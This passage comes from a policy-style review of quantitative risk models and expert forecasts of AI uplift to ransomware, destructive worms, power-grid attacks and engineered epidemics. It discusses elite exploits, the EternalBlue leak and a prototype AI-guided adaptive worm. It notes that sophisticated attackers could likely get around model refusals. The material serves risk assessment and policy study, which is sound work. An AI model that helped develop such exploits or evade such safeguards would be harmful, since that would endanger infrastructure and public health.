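It is odd that access to AI would reduce the harm an attacker does, since the attacker can choose not to use it. Barrett and colleagues give two reasons for these reductions and think the two work together.

The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 could create friction, for example by misleading the people who relied on it. They therefore lowered their estimates for several factors in the espionage scenario and for the size of the ransom in the large-firm ransomware scenario. Because the factors are multiplied together, small reductions add up, and a 5% fall in each of four factors lowers the total by about 19%. The simulated experts acknowledged that a leading state could probably limit such friction.

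The other reason is the shape of the simulated experts' ranges, which has nothing to do with AI's usefulness. The experts saw the baseline ranges, many of which stretch much further above the most likely value than below it, but they often answered with narrower and more symmetrical ranges. In the example of the gangs, the baseline limits of 1 and 61 gave an average of 17. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but gives a range that fits limits of 4 and 22, the average drops to (4 + 40 + 22) ÷ 6 = 11, and the model records a 35% fall in the number of gangs. If this happened to two factors, the total would fall by 58%.

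Barrett and colleagues give the same explanation for the factors that fell in the data breach, access broker and denial-of-service scenarios. In those scenarios, increases in other factors outweighed the decreases. The seven overall increases are therefore also distorted measures of AI's effect, and some are probably too small. The modellers could have removed much of the distortion by asking the simulated experts to estimate the no-AI case too, and dividing by that estimate instead of the original baseline.

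### Dividing the increase among the factors

In the worked example that introduced the basic formula, the expected loss rose from $10 million to $24.75 million. How much of that increase is due to the higher success rate depends on the order of the changes. The higher rate adds $5 million if it comes first and $8.25 million if it comes last, when the other changes have already raised the loss to $16.5 million.

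Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, settle this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order. Four factors have 24 orders. Barrett and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the loss, which makes the calculation much simpler. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each factor adds the same amount in every order:

| Factor | Ratio | Natural logarithm | Share |
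|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.2 | 0.182 | 20.1% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.25 | 0.223 | 24.6% |
| Probability of success | 1.5 | 0.405 | 44.7% |
| Harm per success | 1.1 | 0.095 | 10.5% |
| Total | 2.475 | 0.906 | 100% |

A factor that falls gets a negative share, and Barrett and colleagues scale the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attackers and halved their success rate, the shares would be 50% and −50%, even though the loss would be unchanged. The shares also don't measure the size of the uplift, since their absolute values add up to 100% whether the loss rises by 5% or tenfold.

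None of the four main factors consistently drives the uplift across the nine scenarios. A factor can account for most of it in one scenario and fall in another. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest driver, and the simulated experts cited two reasons: the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

The ransomware estimates for smaller firms fit this. If the same method is applied to the most likely values above, a higher chance of success accounts for about 57% of the uplift from October 2025 AI, new gangs for 21%, greater harm for 13% and extra attempts for 9%. With saturating AI, a higher chance of success accounts for 44% and new gangs for 34%. Barrett and colleagues use averages instead of most likely values, so their shares will differ somewhat.

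They also broke down the change in the chance of success by attack step. Initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact had more influence than the other tactics. The pattern varied a great deal, and in some scenarios initial access became less likely to succeed with AI.

In the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, the modellers asked experts for new estimates of only these five steps, because the other four already had baselines of at least 85%. Steps that weren't re-estimated couldn't show any uplift, so the list may reflect the 85% cutoff as much as the effect of AI.

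### Which steps still hold attackers back

The step that AI improves most isn't necessarily the one that stops most attacks. For the human estimates of the ransomware scenario, SaferAI measured this separately, using the formula:

share of the obstacle = ln(chance of success at the step) ÷ ln(chance of success of the whole attack)

A step that always succeeds gets 0%, and the shares add up to 100%. With the most likely baseline values, execution makes up 25% of the obstacle, initial access 19%, lateral movement 16% and privilege escalation 13%.

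SaferAI used the full distributions and ranked the obstacles slightly differently. Without AI, privilege escalation was a bigger obstacle than lateral movement, probably because its range of success probabilities extends down to 25%, which lowers its average. With October 2025 AI, lateral movement was the bigger obstacle of the two, because the AI made privilege escalation considerably easier but helped little with lateral movement. The change in privilege escalation accounted for most of the rise in the overall chance of success. Initial access was the second-largest obstacle without AI and with October 2025 AI. It mattered less with saturating AI, where privilege escalation and lateral movement were comparatively harder.

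This supports dividing a small firm's network into separate zones and keeping a backup that an intruder can't reach. The simulated experts reasoned similarly when they predicted little uplift for lateral movement, since better technique doesn't get an intruder from one network to another if the two aren't connected. This finding depends less on the exact dollar totals than most do, but it still depends on nine people's judgement about one type of victim.

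Better data on a single factor would not make the totals much more certain, because all four main factors contribute similar amounts of uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues found this by testing how far the distribution of the total would shift if they knew one of the factors exactly.

### Where newer AI falls on the curve

AI developers have released more capable systems since October 2025, so the lower level is out of date. Its BountyBench score was already old then, because the benchmark's developers published it in May 2025. For a system released in 2026, the estimates for October 2025 AI are a rough lower bound, and the estimates for saturating AI apply only if the system can solve nearly every task on both benchmarks.

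Reaching the top of the scale takes a smaller share of tasks on Cybench than on BountyBench. The hardest Cybench task with expert estimates ranks 38th of 42, so an AI that solves 38 tasks, or about 90%, reaches the top under the simplest of Barrett and colleagues' conversion rules. For BountyBench, they add up the ranks of the solved tasks. An AI that solved half the tasks, with an average mix of difficulties, would reach the fifth of ten levels, and one that solved every task except the easiest would miss the top level.

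In the human estimates for the ransomware scenario, yearly loss rose far more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. Even a very high Cybench score is therefore little help in judging how close a system is to the upper estimates without a score on BountyBench's Detect tasks. The intermediate estimates for the other eight scenarios are even less reliable, because the simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI.

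SaferAI has published the code for its simulated experts and, after the report appeared, said it would release all nine models with their estimates in the coming months. In the report, outsiders can check only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms factor by factor. The human estimates for that scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, so repeating the process for the other eight would cost roughly $80,000. SaferAI has also said it is working on adding other risk indicators, including tests on simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

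## GovAI's models of computer worms and power-grid attacks

Halstead and Righetti modelled one rare and very expensive kind of attack, a destructive computer worm, whereas SaferAI's modellers asked how much AI would add to attacks that already happen often. Halstead and Righetti looked for the bottleneck, the skill whose scarcity mostly prevents such worm attacks, and then asked how much harm would follow if AI gained that skill and made it common. Their model has far fewer parameters than SaferAI's, and it doesn't estimate how likely AI is to reach that ability. GovAI researchers also looked for a bottleneck in attacks on the US power grid and didn't find a single one.

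### The hardest part of a worm

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of computers. They leave out worms that spy, flood networks with traffic or damage machinery.

Worms often spread using an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker remotely run any code with at least administrator privileges, and works against more than 10 million systems. They hypothesize that developing such an exploit is much harder than all the other work on a destructive worm combined.

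Worms used to be easy to make. Around 2000, hobbyists and lone hackers released them regularly. One person made ILOVEYOU in perhaps two weeks, and it infected about 50 million computers. Then email filters improved, and Microsoft began to issue regular patches to repair flaws. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, and only two appeared after 2008, both in 2017.

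The WannaCry and NotPetya worms both used EternalBlue, an elite exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed by 2012, reportedly after nearly a year of work, and used secretly for spying. A group known as the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017. North Korean hackers released WannaCry on 12 May, and Russian hackers released NotPetya on 27 June. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment, because a scarce exploit suddenly became publicly available while little else changed. Two states built destructive worms with it within eleven weeks of the leak, after eight years without a major worm of any kind.

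This is only one case, though, and it has two possible explanations. Russia and North Korea may have been unable to develop elite exploits themselves. Or they may have had some but saved them for spying, and used the leaked exploits because Microsoft had already released a patch that would soon make them useless. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably develop its own and are less sure about North Korea. Either way, elite exploits were scarce even for states.

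The leak also provides some evidence against the hypothesis. Any hacker could download EternalBlue, and many presumably wanted to cause havoc, but only states produced worms as damaging as WannaCry. Even North Korea's hackers left many errors in their code. So the rest of the work must be fairly hard too, at least in the few months before most computers had the patch. On Halstead and Righetti's rough assumptions, WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months. If between one and five people worked on EternalBlue for a year, EternalBlue took 12 to 60 person-months. The middle values, 12 and 36, differ by only a factor of three.

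Prices are stronger evidence that lone hackers can't develop elite exploits. Brokers who resell to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for each exploit. If even a small share of the world's lone hackers could make them, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

An AI that is good at developing exploits would probably also be good at writing the rest of a worm, since both depend on programming skill. But if AI helped only with exploits, lone hackers might still struggle to finish the worm.

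Expert reviewers also pointed out that attackers may not need an elite exploit. They might instead combine several weaker ones, trick users into helping the worm spread, or use AI to let a worm change its own code as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti leave out this last type of worm, but Guan, Blanchard and colleagues have since built something close to it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes their prototype, which takes over computing power on the machines it infects and uses it to run the AI that guides its spread. According to Scientific American, they created it in an isolated virtual environment. An AI that can't produce elite exploits may therefore still pose a worm risk.

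### What the worms of 2017 cost, and what they could have cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. That may make them the two most expensive cyberattacks ever.

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down those firms' supply chains. The total is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. It may be too high, because rival firms could have picked up the lost sales. But it also leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. They also scaled up a Ukrainian minister's claim about losses in his country and got only $2.6 billion, an estimate they trust less.

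Nobody seems to have studied WannaCry's total cost systematically. Scaling up the losses of England's National Health Service gives an estimate of about $1 billion, and assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection gives an upper limit of about $4 billion.

Both attacks could easily have been worse. WannaCry contained a "kill switch", which a security researcher triggered about seven hours into the attack, and NotPetya's makers designed it to hit Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti compare four estimates of what a worst-case version would have cost:

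| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry's infections double every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders' reactions |
| Apply Ukraine's claimed loss of 0.5% of GDP to the whole world | $408 billion | Nobody can verify the claim |
| Replace 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
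| Use scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's for a ransomware worm that spreads by email | $85 billion to $193 billion | Lloyd's doesn't fully explain its method |

The third figure seems to contain an arithmetic error, because 100 million computers at $500 each comes to $50 billion. The first method is very sensitive to timing. Six extra hours of spread would bring the damage to $66 billion, and eight would more than triple that, to $210 billion.

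In practice a worm slows down as it runs out of uninfected computers and companies disconnect their machines. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has already shut down because a tenth of its computers are infected loses much less when the worm reaches the rest. Halstead and Righetti therefore estimate roughly $100 billion in damage for a worst case in 2017.

Modern computers are better defended, so GovAI uses about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the damage from a worm released today. It gives inconsistent lower limits, using $10 billion when discussing damage but $1 billion when combining damage with the survey answers.

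### Capability, willingness and damage

The risk model divides attackers into five classes, according to the highest level they can reach on RAND's scale. For each class, "capability" is the probability that an attacker could make a destructive worm within a year. "Willingness" is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would release one if able to. The formulas are:

p = capability × willingness, for each class

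P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)

expected damage = P(attack) × damage per attack

The product in the second line is the chance that none of the classes attacks. The model covers only the first major attack in a year, because Halstead and Righetti found it too hard to model how that attack could inspire imitators or push defenders to improve.

They split capability into developing an elite exploit and doing everything else. Their median estimates without further progress in AI are:

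| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist (OC1) | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Individual professional (OC2) | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers (OC3) | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran (OC4) | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| State such as the US, China or Russia (OC5) | 95% | 100% | 3% |

More capable attackers are less willing to release a worm. There are perhaps a million hobbyists, so at least one of them would almost certainly release one for fun or for political reasons. Criminal gangs have more to lose, because a worm that disrupts whole countries attracts the police. In 2008 the gang behind the Conficker worm gained control of about 10 million computers but never used them for a significant attack, because the worm had drawn too much attention.

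States have to consider retaliation and damage to their own side, as when NotPetya also hit Russian companies. North Korea has less to fear from both, but worms have earned it little. WannaCry's victims paid about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in 2025.

Multiplying these medians gives a 4.2% chance of a major worm attack per year, nearly all of it from states. The expected damage is $420 million a year if each attack causes $10 billion in damage, and $6.3 billion a year if each causes $150 billion.

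Halstead and Righetti represent AI's help with an imagined study at the end of 2025, which finds that access to frontier AI lets 25% of individual professional hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They call this "Elite Exploit Uplift". They assume that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

In a rough calculation, raising the 0.1% in the table to 25% and changing nothing else increases the chance of an attack from 4.2% to 5.8%. If every OC3 team and OC4 state could also develop elite exploits, the chance would reach 9.5%. Without the bottleneck, the total stays down mostly because gangs and states are unwilling to attack and lone hackers struggle with the rest of the work.

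But the formula handles large classes badly. Suppose 100 individual professionals would be willing to release a worm, and each has a 2% chance of being able to make one (25% × 8%). If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one can do it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The formula gives 2% × 85% = 1.7%, because it assumes that either everyone in a class can make a worm or no one can. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since hackers who use the same AI would tend to fail at the same steps. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better. Without one, the model could greatly underestimate the risk from lone hackers, the group whose ability the imagined AI is supposed to change.

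### What the survey respondents thought

Halstead and Righetti also put these questions to cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in two waves and paid participants about $700 each on average. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 8 experts and 13 superforecasters. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 4 experts and 13 superforecasters. The capability and willingness figures come from the second wave.

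The groups broadly agreed that elite exploits are the hardest part. They disagreed much more about who would attack:

| Attacker | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| OC2 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| OC3 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| OC4 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| OC5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Applying the formula to each group's median answers gives a yearly chance of a major worm attack of about 4% for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts, assuming no further AI progress. The historical rate is about 13%, based on two attacks since 2009. Most of the experts' 38% comes from the 35% chance they gave that one of the most capable states would be willing to release a worm in a given year. NotPetya is the only known case in about 26 years, which suggests a chance closer to 4%. There were only four experts, so one or two unusual answers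 could explain their high estimate.

Halstead and Righetti report that the three groups' estimates of expected damage usually agree to within a factor of ten. The estimates are not fully independent, because Halstead and Righetti moved their own towards the survey answers where the evidence on capability was ambiguous. They also supplied the figures for damage per attack for all three groups, since they didn't ask respondents for them.

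The second wave let respondents update their estimates after Anthropic reported on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks, but they had no chance to discuss their answers with each other or the researchers and then revise them. The researchers recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report. Many of the questions were about a hypothetical AI, so nobody will be able to score those answers for accuracy.

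### Modelled and direct estimates

Respondents in the first wave also estimated the overall risk directly, without the formula. The main results with Elite Exploit Uplift are:

| Method | Quantity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Expected yearly damage from the first major worm attack | Up by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Direct estimate | Chance of at least one worm attack in 2026 that costs $10 billion or more | Roughly tripled |
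| Direct estimate | Total expected damage from destructive worms in 2026 | Up two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

Both methods suggest a large increase, but the direct estimates seem to imply more damage. For example, if the total tripled to $30 billion, AI would account for $20 billion, twice the top of the modelled range. Part of the gap arises because the model counts only the first worm attack in the year, while the direct estimates include them all. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, whereas respondents who estimated the total directly could allow for that.

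The respondents also started from a high baseline. Their estimates rose at most fivefold to reach tens of billions of dollars, so they must have put expected damage without further AI progress at several billion dollars a year. Damage from WannaCry and NotPetya together has averaged less than $1 billion a year since 2009. A higher baseline can still be reasonable, because a 3% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack would add $3 billion to expected annual damage, and such an attack would probably not appear in a record this short.

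These figures are very uncertain. For each group, the top of the model's 90% range for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the bottom. Halstead and Righetti present the results only as a guide to the order of magnitude, but think they are enough to justify testing AI systems for this ability. Even the low end of the modelled increase, $1 billion a year, equals the threshold in California's SB 53. However, Halstead and Righetti deliberately don't say how much risk is acceptable.

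### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The survey also covered two alternatives to releasing the AI openly with no safeguards. A developer could keep the model on its own servers, train it to refuse harmful requests and block attempts to bypass those refusals. Or it could give trusted defenders unrestricted access for four months and then let anyone download the model. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

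GovAI's researchers expected safeguards to work mainly against less skilled attackers, since sophisticated ones could probably get around them. Such safeguards could still be valuable, because the less skilled group, unlike the sophisticated group, almost certainly includes someone willing to attack.

Some respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be long enough, perhaps because users are slow to install patches. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of common software now do so within two weeks to three months. If it takes three months, defenders have only one month to find the flaws and write the patches. AI can speed up that work, but it can do much less to get users to install the patches sooner.

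For this reason, Halstead and Righetti expect more capable AI to increase the risk from worms for two weeks to three months after its release, and they are unsure about the longer term. Defenders could start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software with new versions checked with AI before release.

### The capability may arrive early

The median expert expected AI to reach Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. During the survey, the best AI systems were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic has since announced Claude Mythos, a model that Halstead and Righetti describe as a dramatic improvement in developing exploits, and they now think both forecasts look conservative.

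When GovAI's researchers published the report in July 2026, they didn't think AI had met their condition, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would meet it. They had not examined Mythos's exploits in depth, so they based this judgement on public information. The condition depends on access as well as skill, so attackers could gain the capability without further progress in AI if a developer openly released a model of that level or somebody stole one.

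### Why the power grid is different

GovAI's power-grid report concerns a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in economic damage in the United States. GovAI estimates that this much damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, which works out to about $143 per person per day.

Such conversions vary a lot. According to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge described a grid attack that leaves 93 million people without power and causes losses of up to $1 trillion. That is nearly eleven times the damage per person, so a modeller who used the Lloyd's figures could reach $100 billion in damage with a much smaller or shorter blackout.

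GovAI analysed two ways to cause the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a failure that spreads through the grid and then prevent power from being restored. The researchers did not find a single narrow technical skill that limits attackers in either case. The main constraint seems to be operational capacity, because attackers would have to coordinate many abilities against dozens or hundreds of targets.

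How much a single AI skill raises an attack's chance of success depends on the attacker's chances at the other tasks. If an attacker has a 1% chance at one task and is certain to complete all the others, an AI that solves the hard task raises the attack's chance of success from 1% to 100%. If the attacker instead has a 10% chance at each of four tasks, the overall chance is 0.01%, and an AI that solves one of them raises it only to 0.1%.

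Stuxnet, the US and Israeli worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, shows that code can be a small part of the cost of a physical attack. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of $3 million to $20 million for the malware and its exploits, in 2005 dollars, and $1 billion to $2 billion for the whole operation, including human spies and mock centrifuges for testing. A free exploit would therefore have saved at most a few per cent of the total.

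GovAI considers the $100 billion grid attack a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed around it. An AI that let less skilled attackers carry out an attack that large would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but outside an active conflict they have strong reasons not to, chiefly the risk of retaliation or escalation. It is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

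A test for this scenario is also harder to design. A developer worried about worms can check whether its AI helps people develop elite exploits, but no single technical exercise would show whether an AI can help a small group coordinate attacks on a hundred targets.

GovAI suggests that grid attacks causing $10 billion in damage may provide more useful capability thresholds, because such attacks seem qualitatively easier to carry out. If damage scales with the number of people affected, an attack of that size would leave about 10 million people without power for a week. That is much closer to the larger of SaferAI's two infrastructure scenarios, in which an OC4 attacker targets a utility with 7 to 9 million customers.

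## Models and forecasts of AI-enabled biological attacks

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, so modellers of biological attacks have no record of past incidents comparable to the one for ransomware. Righetti estimates deaths by starting with the number of people who have relevant training. Williams and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asked experts directly for the probability of an epidemic. Both put the annual probability well below 1% without further help from AI and at 1% to 1.5% with it, but they define the event differently and make different assumptions about the AI.

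### From training to deaths

Righetti models "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He leaves out states and larger organisations, partly because some of them may already be able to do it, in which case AI would change less. His formula is:

expected deaths per year = people with the training and money × share who could make a virus in a laboratory × share of those who could also carry out the attack × share who would try in a given year × chance that an epidemic follows × deaths if it does

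He estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Factor, without further AI help | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the training and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could also carry out the attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
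| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

For all three groups, he gives a successful release a 20% chance of killing at least 10,000 people, and assumes 2.5 million deaths if it does. His tables label the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but he uses it as the share who would succeed.

The number of people is the firmest estimate. US universities award about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. Righetti multiplied this by 16 to cover 16 years of graduates, by 60% to count only those who could afford an attempt, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gave about 87,000. He raised this to 150,000 after checking private sources.

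Success in the laboratory depends on how long people keep trying. The experts in FRI's survey thought a STEM graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. But Righetti estimates that of the attackers who put in one month, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. On the survey's figures, those who persist for at least a year account for 63% of expected successes among graduates. An AI that helped only these people would leave most would-be attackers no more likely to succeed. To raise the overall rate much, it would have to meet the demanding standard of helping novices succeed within three to six months.

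For the third row, Righetti looked at past terrorist attempts to obtain unconventional weapons. Individuals who sought biological weapons succeeded in 10 of 48 recorded cases, or 21%. He argues that the figure should be higher in his model, because anyone who has already managed the laboratory work is probably unusually able. It isn't clear how much higher, because he writes that he raises the novices' figure to 50%, but it is 26% in his detailed tables and 33% in his summary.

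The share of people who would attempt an attack is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti found about two past cases in 200 million person-years in which a STEM graduate might have chosen an epidemic weapon had one been available, a rate of 0.01 per million. For comparison, he puts attempts to assassinate US presidents at nearly 0.1 per million. Some survey answers were as high as 100 per million, but he suspects those respondents misread the question. His range for STEM graduates runs from a tenth of his central value to ten times it. Intelligence agencies could perhaps narrow this range, since they may know of attempts that never became public, but other researchers have little evidence.

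The 20% chance of an epidemic is the product of three judgements (40%, 50% and 80%), rounded up from 16%. Righetti withholds part of the reasoning behind this figure because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't check it as they can the other factors. He bases the death toll on natural epidemics. Most of his sources put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but this falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without the rare epidemics that kill over 100 million people.

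### Recalculating the central estimate

Righetti's central scenario has no safeguards. In it, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus within three months, and judges rate the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. He raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for the PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the share of people who would try in the two non-PhD groups, since people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to work.

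Righetti leaves the third row unchanged, reasoning that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the extra people who now reach that stage.

For the PhDs without AI, the calculation is 150,000 × 20% × 67%, or about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million, they would make 0.006 capable attempts a year. The same steps for every group give:

| Group | Capable people, baseline | Capable attempts per year, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Capable attempts per year, with AI |
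|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 20,000 | 0.0060 | 40,000 | 0.0121 |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 0.0016 | 572,000 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 52,000 | 0.0005 | 520,000 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 124,000 | 0.0081 | 1,132,000 | 0.0568 |

Capable attempts would occur once every 123 years without AI and once every 18 years with it. A fifth of these attempts would lead to an epidemic, so the annual chance of one rises from 0.16% to 1.14% with AI, close to Righetti's published 0.15% and 1.05%. PhDs account for three-quarters of the risk without AI, while STEM graduates account for 60% of the risk with it.

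Changing the inputs one at a time shows where the sevenfold increase comes from:

| Change, each added to the ones above | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others' laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

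Laboratory success accounts for about 81% of the rise in risk on a logarithmic scale, and willingness for the rest. These shares are averaged over the two orders in which the factors can be changed, as in SaferAI's method for dividing up an increase. The 10-percentage-point increase that the imagined trial would measure raises the risk only to 0.47%. The rest of the rise in risk comes from Righetti's assumptions about how other groups and people's intentions would respond. A reader who accepted his baseline could reasonably conclude from such a trial result that the risk had tripled rather than risen sevenfold.

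The unclear figure for carrying out an attack also affects the results. If it is 50% for graduates and others, as in his text, the baseline barely changes, at 0.20%, but the estimate with AI rises to 1.96%.

### Deaths, dollars and the reviewers

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. Multiplying his central values gives about twice as many, 4,100 and 28,000, because his published figures are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation. The average is a better measure of expected loss and is probably higher still. A lognormal curve (one with a long upper tail) fitted to his published ranges has an average about four times its median, which would put expected deaths at roughly 8,000 a year without AI and almost 60,000 with it.

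Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $8.75 million each, a US government figure, which gives roughly $100 billion a year. This total leaves out illness and lost output. It also can't be added to the dollar figures in SaferAI's cyber models, because those count costs to the victims of attacks. The online abstract of Righetti's report gives somewhat different results: a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.

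Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Quantity | Righetti | Median of all eleven reviewers | Median of the six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual chance, with AI | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
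| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The medians are fairly close, but the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which probably moved their estimates towards his. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. The median expert estimate was that AI would leave 350,000 people capable of making a virus, about a third of Righetti's estimate of 981,000.

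The experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic triples, while their median estimate of expected deaths rises by only 40%. This mismatch can occur because each median may come from a different expert, so subtracting one median from another is a poor way to estimate the marginal risk.

In a more severe scenario, AI also makes an attacker's virus more likely to cause an epidemic (30% instead of 20%) and raises the deaths from each epidemic to 10 million. Righetti's estimate becomes 1.3% a year and 52,000 deaths, or about $440 billion. The harm per epidemic contributes most to this estimate. The median expert's estimate was higher, at 68,000 deaths.

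### Asking for the probability directly

FRI's study relies on forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters rather than a formula. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% of them had doctorates. Williams and colleagues asked both groups to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI had passed various tests by early 2026.

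The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Several of the other 12 capabilities had effects of similar size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The study's safeguard forecasts assume instead that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if developers also kept their best models' weights private and guarded those models against attempts to bypass their refusals, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The safeguards therefore removed about nine-tenths of the forecast increase. Williams and colleagues do not estimate how much the same safeguards would reduce the 1.5% risk.

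Most participants thought AI would not match the best team on the virology test until after 2030. In April 2025, before the study came out, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched that team, so the condition for the 1.5% estimate had been met years earlier than most had expected.

A later survey suggests that forecasters don't believe the risk is now 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecast for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though FRI began planning the survey in August 2025, months after o3's result.

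The more likely explanation is that the earlier experts treated a high test score as a sign that AI could also help people in the laboratory, though the two groups also differ and some respondents may not have known about o3. When the score arrived without clear evidence of such help, it meant less than the experts had assumed. A forecast conditional on a test score reflects the effect of the tested ability together with everything else the forecaster expects to be true if AI passes the test.

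Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions of the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues describe, in which AI made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the main tasks. Here the errors went the other way:

| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
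| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change, given that most forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help, but the question was about 2028 and the trial tested AI from mid-2025. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%. They didn't expect either result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

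### Why the two totals can't be compared

| | Righetti | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths | Epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths |
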